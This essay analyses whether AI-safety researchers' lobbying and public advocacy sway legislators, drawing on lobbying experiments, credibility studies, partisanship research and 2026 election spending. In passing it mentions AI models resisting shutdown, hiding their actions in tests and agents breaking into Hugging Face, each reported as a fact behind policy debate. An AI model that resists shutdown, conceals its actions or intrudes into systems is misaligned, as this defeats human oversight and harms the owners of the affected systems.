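Most alignment researchers who brief legislators don't work for them. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments, run between 2016 and 2018, that tested whether outsiders could do as well as people who work for legislators. The experiments involved three lobbyists: a disabled veteran who campaigned as a private citizen, a private college's lobbyist, and the president of a trade association for colleges. All three already had good relationships in the legislature.

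The veteran's experiment took place in a southern legislature and used Zelizer's method, with 16 veterans' bills and in-person meetings. A caucus staffer gave the same information to other legislators. The three college experiments took place in a northern legislature, where the lobbyists sent written material about student aid or building grants. The outcome was whether legislators tweeted their support, which is not a formal act.

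| Experiment | Who provided the information | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted effect in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, 81 legislators | Veteran, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| March 2016, same experiment | Caucus staffer, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| May 2016, 210 legislators | College lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
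| January 2017, 206 legislators | College lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| March 2018, 196 legislators | Trade association president, by email | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect, but the experiments rule out large effects much better than small ones. The veteran met 22 of his 24 legislators, so nearly all of them heard him. The range for his effect stops at 2.9 points, which makes a gain as large as the five points Zelizer found unlikely. The two experiments with the college lobbyist give a combined 95% range of about −3.3 to 0.9 points. So few legislators tweeted that a one-third increase, like the one the Schiffs found in engagement, would be only about one point, which the data can barely exclude.

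In 2018, no legislator in either group tweeted. Camp and colleagues therefore report a standard error of zero for that experiment, but the measurement is not precise. With no tweets from 96 legislators, the true rate could still be about 3%.

In the two college-lobbyist experiments, every legislator got an email asking for a tweet, and only some also got the one-page research report. Adding the report seems to have made little difference. Because every legislator got the request, the experiments can't show whether the request itself worked.

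Camp and colleagues' adjusted figures are too uncertain to support their conclusion that the information was influential when it came from the staffer. The raw gap was more than ten points, but two popular bills had by chance gone disproportionately to the staffer's group. Correcting for this reduced the effect to four points, with a standard error of 3.1, and luck could easily produce an effect of that size. The gap between the staffer and the veteran was about five points, with a standard error of nearly four. Zelizer's earlier result makes it more believable that the staffer had an effect. But the study compared only one staffer with one veteran, so any difference might reflect the two people rather than their jobs.

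The experiments also left out some of the most important legislators. The college lobbyist had to contact party leaders regardless, so they could not be randomly assigned, and the trade association experiment excluded key committee leaders. Camp and colleagues point out that their lobbyists arrived when the text of the bills was largely final. Lobbyists may have more influence when they help to draft a bill or persuade a committee chair to take it up. If so, CAIP may have been right to spend its time on a model law and on offices' draft bills, although those bills didn't pass.

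### Why attention may not lead to action

The Schiffs and Camp's team could both be right. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 offices click on a plain email and 67 click on one with a story. Suppose also that one in 20 of the offices that click co-sponsors a bill, and that no other office does. The plain email then leads to 2.5 co-sponsorships per 1,000 offices and the story to about 3.4. Clicks rise by a third, but the campaign gains less than one co-sponsor per 1,000 offices. Researchers would need more than 60,000 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and the country has only about 7,300 state legislators.

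The extra clicks may also be worth less, since someone who opens a fact sheet only because of a story is probably less committed than someone who would have opened it anyway.

Clicking is also private and carries no political risk, while a co-sponsor's name is public. Few groups oppose help for colleges or veterans, but Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that political groups favouring lighter AI regulation were spending record amounts against state candidates who backed tougher rules. A legislator who is convinced by a briefing on AI may still decide that co-sponsoring a bill isn't worth the risk.

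Information can also push people in opposite directions. If a briefing on compulsory audits persuades five legislators to support a bill and turns another five against it, the average effect on support is zero, even though ten people changed their minds.

### Messages from constituents

Legislators have more reason to please voters than to please visiting experts. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. They also describe an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbying legislators' staff over dinner raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, while lobbying staff in the capitol building didn't work. Relationships and votes may therefore influence legislators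 in ways that a fact sheet can't. Researchers may be uneasy about taking staffers to dinner, but they can ask supporters to call their own representatives.

The effect of constituents' calls probably depends on who makes them. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators' agendas respond to both local constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans have more influence. A few dozen party activists who bring up AI regulation may therefore influence a legislator more than a poll showing that most people want it.

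Letters to legislators may be losing some of their value. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which researchers sent legislators letters written by people and by a language model. Legislators answered both at almost the same rate on gun control and health policy, and answered the model's letters more often on education. A campaign could generate thousands of such letters, but if offices can't tell which letters are real, they may start to discount all of them, including those from voters who are frightened about AI. A reply also shows only that a letter got some attention, and many offices reply to anybody who writes.

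### Repeated contact, famous scientists and crises

Campaigners can fairly object that a single email or meeting does not represent their work well, and there is little evidence on the effect of repetition. Camp and colleagues compared legislators who received the college lobbyist's research in neither year, in one year or in both. Support was 2.4% among those who never received it and 1.2% among those who received it twice. With 85 legislators in each group, that is a difference of one tweet. In his doctoral dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) found that legislators did appear to respond to repeated messages. Neither study tested several years of contact with the same office.

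The dissertation also covers cues, the signals legislators take from close colleagues. Briefings and cues together raised support by more than the sum of their separate effects. This fits García Martínez's account of early supporters bringing in their colleagues. It also means an experiment can miss part of a briefing's effect. If a legislator who hears a briefing persuades a colleague in the control group, both become more supportive and the gap between the groups shrinks.

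Democratic lawmakers from different states share bill language and information about industry lobbying in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", according to Axios. A researcher who briefs one member may therefore reach legislators in a dozen other states.

None of these experiments tested the effect of a famous scientist. ControlAI relies on famous names when it hands over the list of people who signed the extinction statement. It could test the list's effect by leaving it out of a randomly chosen half of its briefings. The effect of a crisis is harder to study because a crisis reaches every legislator at once, leaving no comparison group. Researchers would need an experiment already running when the crisis came to see whether the same briefing worked better afterwards. Nobody seems to have had one running when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

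### A trial that could settle more of this

A new state-level effort by Americans for Responsible Innovation offers a good opportunity to test whether expert advice changes what lawmakers do. Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026) reports that the group will identify emerging bills across the country and offer state lawmakers its expertise. It presumably can't help everyone at once, so if it chose at random whom to help first, the legislators still waiting would be a fair comparison group.

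The trial should compare the same briefing from an outside alignment researcher and from a legislature's own nonpartisan staff, because the existing evidence on that comparison is the most suggestive and the least certain. Rutgers (2024) describes a project on another kind of insider, state legislators with scientific training who could pass research on to their colleagues, and the trial could include them too. The trial should start before the bills are final, and the researchers should publish in advance which outcomes they will count.

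Researchers would need about 680 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in co-sponsorship from 10% to 15%. CAIP took almost two years to hold 406 meetings. Zelizer's method might need only about 170 meetings, because a meeting that covers four bills counts four times, but it only works for advice about particular bills. A legislator who hears that AI could escape human control will remember it when considering other AI bills, including those meant to serve as the comparison. To test that message, researchers would have to compare legislators who heard it with legislators who didn't, preferably in different states so that the two groups are less likely to talk to each other.

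Even a very large trial could reliably detect only large effects on whether bills become law. Suppose researchers briefed legislators in 25 states but not in the other 25, and each state considered one AI bill. About 16% of the bills in VCU's count passed. The briefings would have to raise that rate to around 50% for the trial to reliably detect the change. To find smaller effects, researchers will have to trace how particular clauses got into bills, by comparing drafts and asking the staffers who wrote them.

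## Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

A briefing can win a co-sponsor for a bill and still do more harm than good if other lawmakers stop believing the researcher's test results. Researchers who prefer to supply evidence rather than campaign fear this, while those who prefer plain speaking think the fear is exaggerated. The experiments suggest that researchers lose very different amounts of credibility by telling a committee that a new model resists shutdown, urging Congress to require audits, or telling voters to elect Democrats because they would regulate AI. Both sides tend to treat all of these as one thing, "advocacy".

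How much advocacy damages scientists' credibility also depends on the audience. Most experiments measure the public's trust, but alignment researchers probably depend more on the trust of officials, who decide whom to invite back, and of colleagues, who review their papers and offer them jobs.

### Describing a danger and backing a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 Americans the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. The publisher's summary, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), lists the versions: a recent finding, the risks of climate change, the pros and cons of several policies, a general call for action, a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants, and a call to build more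 nuclear plants. Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear plants.

Asking for a specific policy wasn't enough to damage Wilson's credibility, since his equally specific request about coal didn't. In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, one of Kotcher's co-authors advises more caution with specific policies that are unpopular. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one pair of policies. With only about 200 people reading each version, the experiment could also have missed a small loss of credibility. Conservatives trusted Wilson less whether or not he advocated anything.

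*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, with slightly different results. Climate scientists gained credibility when they wrote newspaper articles suggesting education campaigns. When they recommended regulation instead, the gain disappeared, and they were no more credible than scientists who had only given information. If this holds for AI, researchers might be able to recommend compulsory audits without losing credibility.

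The Dutch experiment on paved gardens found that advocacy slightly improved readers' ratings of the author. Van Sebille and colleagues randomly gave 996 people either the neutral text or the one urging them to remove their tiles, then asked them to rate the author on nine qualities, such as competence, honesty and care for society. Average ratings were above five out of seven for both texts. The advocate rated roughly 0.16 points higher, an estimate based on the reported significance level.

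Advocacy may not have produced this gain. The advocate also wrote in the first person and had removed his own tiles, and readers found his text much more personal and informal. His clearest advantage was that he seemed more sensitive, so readers may have liked the warmer tone or that he had followed his own advice. The advocacy was also mild, and fewer than 40% of those who read it thought the author's personal views had shaped the text. People who cared little about climate change tended to trust the advocate slightly less than the neutral author, while those who cared a lot tended to trust him slightly more.

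Protesting damages a scientist's credibility more than writing an article does. In the first of two American experiments by Thürmer and colleagues, 491 people compared a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave public lectures. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of seven and the lecturer's at 5.65, but agreed with both about equally. The activist had also said they saw no strong divide between research and activism, which would make many people doubt the research.

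In the second experiment, police had arrested the activist for trying to block a goods train. The 636 participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.7 out of ten, compared with 8.2 for a scientist who taught and organised lectures. They also trusted other scientists in the activist's field a little less. Some of the gap may come from the description of the scientist who taught as someone who "provides evidence-based information" to anyone who asks. But a researcher who blocked the entrance to a data centre would probably still lose some credibility, and so would their colleagues.

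### Taking a party's side

Kotcher's team did not test partisan statements, and participants rated even the nuclear post as more scientific than political. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) tested what happens when scientists reveal their politics. They showed about 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics whose political posts were based on real tweets. The table compares each kind of scientist with a politically neutral one.

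| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Public's willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 Americans gave much the same results. The averages don't show how responses differed by party. Democrats trusted Democratic-leaning scientists about as much as neutral ones and trusted Republican ones less, while Republicans generally favoured moderately Republican scientists. Scientists who post about politics can therefore go years hearing only from people who approve.

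*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) found larger losses of trust when a scientific journal took a political side. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told half of his participants that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and told the rest about the journal's new visual design. He analysed the answers of 3,885 people who supported Biden or Trump.

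News of the endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and raised Biden supporters' trust by 0.11, which widened the gap between the two groups from 0.39 standard deviations to about 1.35. Zhang also offered participants articles from a choice of sources on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article 23% of the time, compared with 37% for those who had not. There was little sign that the endorsement changed opinions of either candidate.

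Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science*, ran three similar experiments with 6,281 people. The endorsements reduced trust in science mainly among moderates and conservatives. The loss of trust among moderates matters because a researcher who needs votes from both parties can't dismiss them as people who would never have listened.

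Surprise seems to make the damage worse. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were sure it had happened. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research in which a persuasive tone reduced trust in scientists when the audience had expected them to inform, but not when the scientists were open about their motives. An open advocate may therefore lose less trust than a scientist who claims to be neutral but whose campaign donations are later reported.

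### Officials and colleagues

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public, most of the topics were climate change or elections, and none of the scientists studied AI. *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews a much larger body of research on climate scientists. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, the reviewers found no consistent evidence that advocacy helps or harms credibility, and any effects were usually modest.

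Officials may react differently from the public. They meet advocates every day, so a request for a bill shouldn't surprise them, and the staffers Wasil met were disappointed when he had no bill to request. But officials also notice quickly which side a visitor is on. The results of Camp's comparison of a staffer with a veteran were too uncertain to show whether legislators discount advocates, and nobody asked the legislators whom they trusted.

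Alabrese and colleagues also showed profiles of scientists to 135 journalists, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic scientists were close to zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberals. Congressional offices have political leanings too, so a researcher's posts could make some offices less willing to listen without affecting others.

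Other scientists judge an advocate's credibility by a different standard than the public does. In *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, Messling and colleagues (2025) interviewed 47 climate scientists about their concerns and distinguished the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that other scientists will doubt an advocate's ability to produce objective work. A poll of the public can't measure those doubts, because only other specialists can judge whether someone ran an experiment properly.

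Scientists may overestimate how much advocacy damages their credibility with the public. When Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the public's reaction to political posts, the scientists expected a larger penalty than the experiment found. In AI, colleagues and employers may be the greater worry. A computer scientist at OpenAI, for example, probably has more to fear from a manager than from the public. This might explain why so many people signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously, though they didn't have to give reasons.

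### Supporting a bill

A researcher who endorses compulsory audits is roughly like Dr Wilson asking for limits on coal plants. The request is specific, but most Americans say they want more regulation of AI, so the researcher should lose little public trust. Calling for a ban on superintelligence could damage trust more, as Dr Wilson's support for nuclear power did. The staffers who met Green-Lowe's team ended meetings soon after the team raised a ban, but this is better evidence of what they thought possible than of whether they still trusted him.

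The researcher also has to consider which parts of a bill to endorse. The scientists in Alabrese's study thought it more acceptable to give opinions within their expertise than outside it. An alignment researcher knows why a test just before release may miss problems that arose while the company was using the model internally, but may know no more than anyone else about whether Congress should override state laws, which is a question about federal power. The FRONTIER Act covers both subjects, so the researcher could state that they endorse only the audits and incident reports.

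The harder problem is that a policy can become partisan after a researcher has endorsed it. In one of Alabrese's experiments, economists who posted research whose conclusions suited Democrats lost credibility with Republicans, even though they stated no political allegiance. If Trahan goes ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, a researcher who praised its audit rules in the summer may look like a Democrat by the winter for saying the same thing. Researchers can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by endorsing provisions rather than sponsors and by praising the same provision when the other party proposes it.

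Scientists should also ask what an endorsement will achieve, because it may not persuade the public. Dutch readers of the advocate's text felt no more called to change their gardens than readers of the neutral one. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) told 2,856 Americans about climate protests and found that a scientist's support or participation did not reduce support for oil and gas drilling. So even a small loss of trust needs some justification. For a bill, that would usually be a particular legislator's need for an expert's name or help with the text.

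### When the rule would help the researcher's employer

Suppose an alignment researcher at Anthropic testifies in favour of a law requiring AI companies to write risk reports, which Anthropic already does. The researcher may sincerely think the law would save lives, but a senator who has heard accusations of regulatory capture will want to know whether the researcher is speaking for themselves or for Anthropic.

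The experiments provide only indirect evidence on this, because their scientists had no obvious financial stake in the policies they supported. *There is not one public*, a study of whom Americans trust in science, cites research in which people were more willing to let scientists influence policy if they thought the scientists were motivated by the public interest. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, only 23% of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. People would probably be at least as doubtful about the motives of someone with shares in an AI company.

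Researchers who advocate may also look like hypocrites. Van Sebille and colleagues cite experiments in which climate scientists lost a great deal of credibility when people learned of their large carbon footprints, and the policies they recommended lost support too. A researcher who warns that advanced AI could kill everyone and then goes back to work at a company building it has a similar problem. The usual answer is that careful people should be among those building the most advanced AI, but the researcher should explain this before policymakers ask.

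The researcher should first disclose who the employer is, whether he or she holds shares, and that the company supports the same law and would probably gain from it. This may prevent the kind of surprise that hurt *Nature*, and it avoids the embarrassment of the experts whose undisclosed company ties Casper and colleagues pointed out. But the conflict remains, so the senator should still give the endorsement less weight than one from a scientist with nothing to gain.

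The testimony is more useful where it doesn't depend on the researcher's motives. If the researcher says a model hid its actions in 3% of tests, an outside evaluator with access can repeat the tests. The senator can also ask for a rule that the researcher supports and the company opposes. An Anthropic employee who wants a government office, rather than Anthropic, to choose the company's evaluators gives the senator some reason to believe the rest of the testimony. An employee who can't name such a rule may still be right, but the senator has learned little beyond the company's position.

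### What institutions lose, and what silence tells officials

Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, accepts that individual scientists may take political positions, and says he does so all the time. He objects when journals, universities and national academies do it. Their authority comes from a claim to serve everybody, so a partisan act damages the credibility of many people who had no say in it. Experiments on a single scientist can easily miss this harm. Dr Wilson's posts about climate policy did no noticeable harm to trust in other scientists. But among Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement, trust in American scientists in general fell by about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Their trust in *Nature* itself fell much more, but the smaller drop applied to a whole profession.

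*Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (2026) describes trust in scientists as stable and relatively high for half a century. Over that period, though, Republicans went from trusting scientists more than Democrats did to trusting them substantially less. A few editorials making such endorsements since 2020 can't explain a change on that scale. Zhang's experiment also tested only a single encounter with the news, and he doesn't know how long the effect lasted.

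Pielke also recalls asking Frank Press in 2006 why the US National Academy of Sciences, which Press had led in the 1980s, never studied President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Press said that about 60% of the Academy's members had signed a petition against the plan, so he believed politicians would have dismissed any report, even one from a balanced committee.

This is one man's recollection, and the report was never written, so we can't know how officials would have received it. It also doesn't fit neatly with Pielke's distinction, because the members signed as individuals and the Academy took no position. If Press was right, an institution can lose its credibility when enough of its members advocate as individuals. That would be a problem for the proposal that NeurIPS should lead a scientific consensus on AI policy, since many of the obvious people to write it have signed open letters.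 Yoshua Bengio, for example, signed the Statement on Superintelligence while chairing the International AI Safety Report.

Zhang's results did not change the minds of *Nature*'s editors. Stewart-Williams, who thinks such endorsements are a mistake, quotes their reply that "when candidates threaten a retreat from reason, science must speak out". This is a weak defence of endorsing candidates, because the endorsement seems to have persuaded nobody, but it is a stronger argument for speaking out on policy, since officials also draw conclusions from silence.

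Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that a government testing institute is seriously worried about loss of control. The minister expects a worried institute to say so publicly 60% of the time, and an unworried one to raise an alarm 10% of the time. If the institute says nothing, the minister should lower the chance that it is worried to about 31%. The staff may have kept quiet to protect their credibility, but their silence reassures the minister.

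An institution can avoid this by announcing in advance that it never comments on policy, as the International AI Safety Report does in effect. The minister then can't infer anything from its silence. The institution can still say how serious it thinks the danger is, and in Kotcher's experiment describing risks did not reduce the scientist's credibility. Press's Academy might have done the same for the missile shield by explaining what would and wouldn't work, though its president would still have had to persuade Congress that the members who signed the petition hadn't decided the answer beforehand.

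## Whether advocacy provokes partisanship, organised opposition or a race

Researchers can keep officials' trust and still make the problem they warn about harder to solve. If one party adopts the cause, the other may reject it. Companies that feel threatened may pay to defeat the politicians who support it. If defence officials hear that superintelligence would decide the balance of power, they may try to build it first. A message that avoids one of these effects can cause another. Talk of national security, for example, may reassure Republicans but encourage a race with China.

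### How an issue becomes partisan

Few legislators have firm opinions on a new subject, so they look for familiar cues about which side to take. The most detailed study of how this happened with AI is *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). It surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and followed several AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

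Of the legislators, 65% wanted to start regulating AI rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Most in both parties, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed more over what the government should do. Formal government regulation was favoured by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving the government more staff and expertise in AI.

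The bills show how agreement can break down.

| Bill | What it required | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019, on software that helps decide who stays in jail before trial | Public access to documents about the software, even trade secrets | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019, on AI that reviews video job interviews | Notice to applicants, and their consent | Both parties in favour |
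| Illinois, 2021, amending that law | Reports on applicants' race from some employers using AI | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021, on AI in insurance pricing | Insurers' own tests for discrimination, with reports | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022, on facial recognition | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Some Republicans in favour |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan split. One is how advocates define the problem. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and members argued over whether racial bias existed. After the Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the part about transparency, the bill passed without opposition. Another trigger is the remedy. In Illinois, Republicans who had accepted a notice to applicants objected to compulsory reports.

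Who testifies also matters. Insurers and business groups opposed Colorado's insurance bill, civil-rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the state's facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. The last trigger is a bill's policy area. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which helped keep the debate from becoming another argument about crime.

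Loss of control is somewhat less likely to divide the parties, because it is a new problem that neither is identified with, and legislators of both parties were about equally willing to hear academics on specific questions about AI's ethics or security. But the remedies that many alignment researchers want, such as a licensing agency, involve the kind of larger government that divided the legislators in the survey. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a mild rule to prevent a stronger one and Democrats accept it as a first step. A unanimous vote for transparency may therefore be weak evidence of how the same people would vote on licences.

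The survey has serious limits. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and the sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so it could easily have missed a ten-point gap between the parties. The bills all passed, so any that partisanship blocked are missing. None of them concerned catastrophic risk, and the survey and the bills all date from before most legislators had used a chatbot.

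### Trump's "hoax" and the Republicans who want rules

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's warning, President Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. The day before, he had called demands for regulation "treasonous". In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. David Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

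The Pentagon joined in with a graphic promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism", a reference to the charitable movement that provided much of the early money for AI safety. Republican leaders were telling their party that fear of AI was a Democratic position.

Trump had opposed AI regulation since returning to office, so the warnings can't have caused that position. But they probably provoked the posts, which made AI a test of loyalty to him. Advocates also hired former Biden officials, which may have made it easier to call their cause Democratic.

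But many Republicans did not follow him. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that John Thune was still working with Democrats on AI legislation as the president posted. The three Republicans who signed that week's House letter were Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. Even House Speaker Mike Johnson softened "hoax", telling reporters that Trump meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years. Johnson still didn't want Congress to take the lead, and Common Dreams quotes him calling it "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write the rules.

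NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll also said AI would do society more harm than good. They can't all have been Democrats. If Democrats won 55% of the vote and all their voters agreed, more than a quarter of the other voters must have agreed too.

The election campaign may have divided the parties more than the researchers did. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes Democrats winning in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere by running against data centres and the technology industry. A Republican who lost to such a campaign has little reason to help the Democrats who ran it pass a law. Democrats will have at least 56 senators in January, so they will need up to four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and more to override a veto.

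If advocacy were making AI partisan, Republican voters' concern should have fallen after 14 September while Democrats' concern held steady or rose, and Republican legislators should now be abandoning provisions they supported in the summer. If those legislators vote for compulsory audits in 2027, even in a bill with a Democratic sponsor, the partisan damage was mostly limited to rhetoric. Researchers could also test whether their own involvement contributes to partisanship by showing Republican voters an audit proposal with and without an alignment researcher's endorsement.

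### The campaign against Alex Bores

Well-funded opposition came from super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate the spending with candidates. The first large one for AI, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Its money came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants light federal rules that would override state laws.

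Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator, in 2024. Brown lost, which showed other politicians that they could be defeated for opposing the industry.

The political committee Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. He was the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI, and proposed compulsory independent tests and a possible kill switch. Its advertisements attacked him largely for his past job at the data company Palantir rather than for his work on AI regulation.

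Public First, a pro-regulation network funded by Anthropic's chief executive and other safety advocates, then spent $15 million supporting Bores, compared with the $8 million Leading the Future spent against him, according to NDTV Profit. Transformer puts total spending by all AI committees at more than $27 million. Bores lost the June 2026 Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

The money may not have decided the result. Lasher was the favourite from the start, with endorsements from the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Some observers thought the attacks had made Bores better known. After winning, Lasher said he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company, so it wasn't clear that Leading the Future had gained an ally.

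### What the money bought

The campaign against Bores also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million, the same amount he had given earlier in the year. The committee's only named Democratic donor distanced himself from it in October. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

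The final results look better for Leading the Future than they were.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed had safe seats and would have won without its help. Its network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Candidates who win don't always support their donors' positions either. Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, received over $2 million in support from the committee and then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

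White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Sherrod Brown, whose earlier defeat had been a major success for the crypto committee Fairshake, won a Senate seat again. These results are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because Fairshake alone spent $166 million.

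Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, also won seats in Congress with Public First's help, so the threat did not stop everyone. But an industry needs fewer allies to block a bill than to pass one, and nobody can count any legislators who saw what happened to Bores and decided, without saying so, to work on something else.

### Whether the opposition would have come anyway

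Leading the Future launched before Public First existed, which suggests it was reacting to laws more than to warnings. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, attribute the attack on Bores to anger over his legislation. Cryptocurrency companies built a larger political fund than the AI industry did because regulators threatened their profits, even though nobody was campaigning against cryptocurrency as a threat to humanity.

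Advocates contributed to this opposition, because their campaigns helped pass the laws that provoked it. But a quieter campaign would have avoided it only by failing to get a law passed. Supporters of regulation could, however, choose how to respond. By spending about twice as much as Leading the Future, they helped turn one primary into a national contest between AI companies and gave Lasher the chance to reject both sides.

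OpenAI's subpoenas are a better example of opposition aimed at the advocates themselves. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in connection with Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (cited in Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to.

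OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding its critics, and companies in a lawsuit often demand documents from outsiders. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that The Midas Project had appeared around the time Musk sued, which raised "transparency questions". Johnston replied that his group was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money. OpenAI would not have needed a list of congressional offices to find out who funded the group. Johnston said that insurers later refused to cover his group because of the publicity, and a lack of insurance could stop a small non-profit more effectively than an argument would.

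This account comes mostly from Johnston. If it is right, his group was subpoenaed because it worked against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and it would probably have avoided the subpoena by keeping quiet. Advocacy groups therefore have reason to keep careful records and budget for lawyers.

Comparing politicians would help to separate these causes, because some write AI bills to protect children or musicians and never mention extinction, while others cite catastrophic risk. If industry money goes to defeat whoever proposes the most expensive rules, the rules provoke the opposition. If it goes to defeat those who talk about catastrophe, even when their bills would cost companies little, the message provokes it. The Bores case can't separate the two causes, because he proposed expensive rules and also talked about catastrophe.

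### The argument that security talk starts a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh set out the worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing, because it discourages careful discussion and may start a real race. Developers in a real race would then be tempted to neglect safety. Applied to alignment researchers who brief defence officials, the argument has three premises:

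1. Describing AI as a security issue makes officials see it as a contest with a rival.
2. A contest rewards whoever moves fastest.
3. Moving faster leaves less time to make systems safe.

The first premise has the weakest support. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a commission created by Congress reported in 2021 that America was not ready to compete. Officials saw AI as a competition between countries well before most alignment researchers began to brief them. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public tweets on AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. Only the public's tweets about economics, not those about geopolitics, seemed to influence what members discussed.

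But tweets from the public are very different from a classified briefing by an expert. The 2021 commission also included many technologists, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. So officials may already have held the competitive view partly because earlier experts had taught it to them.

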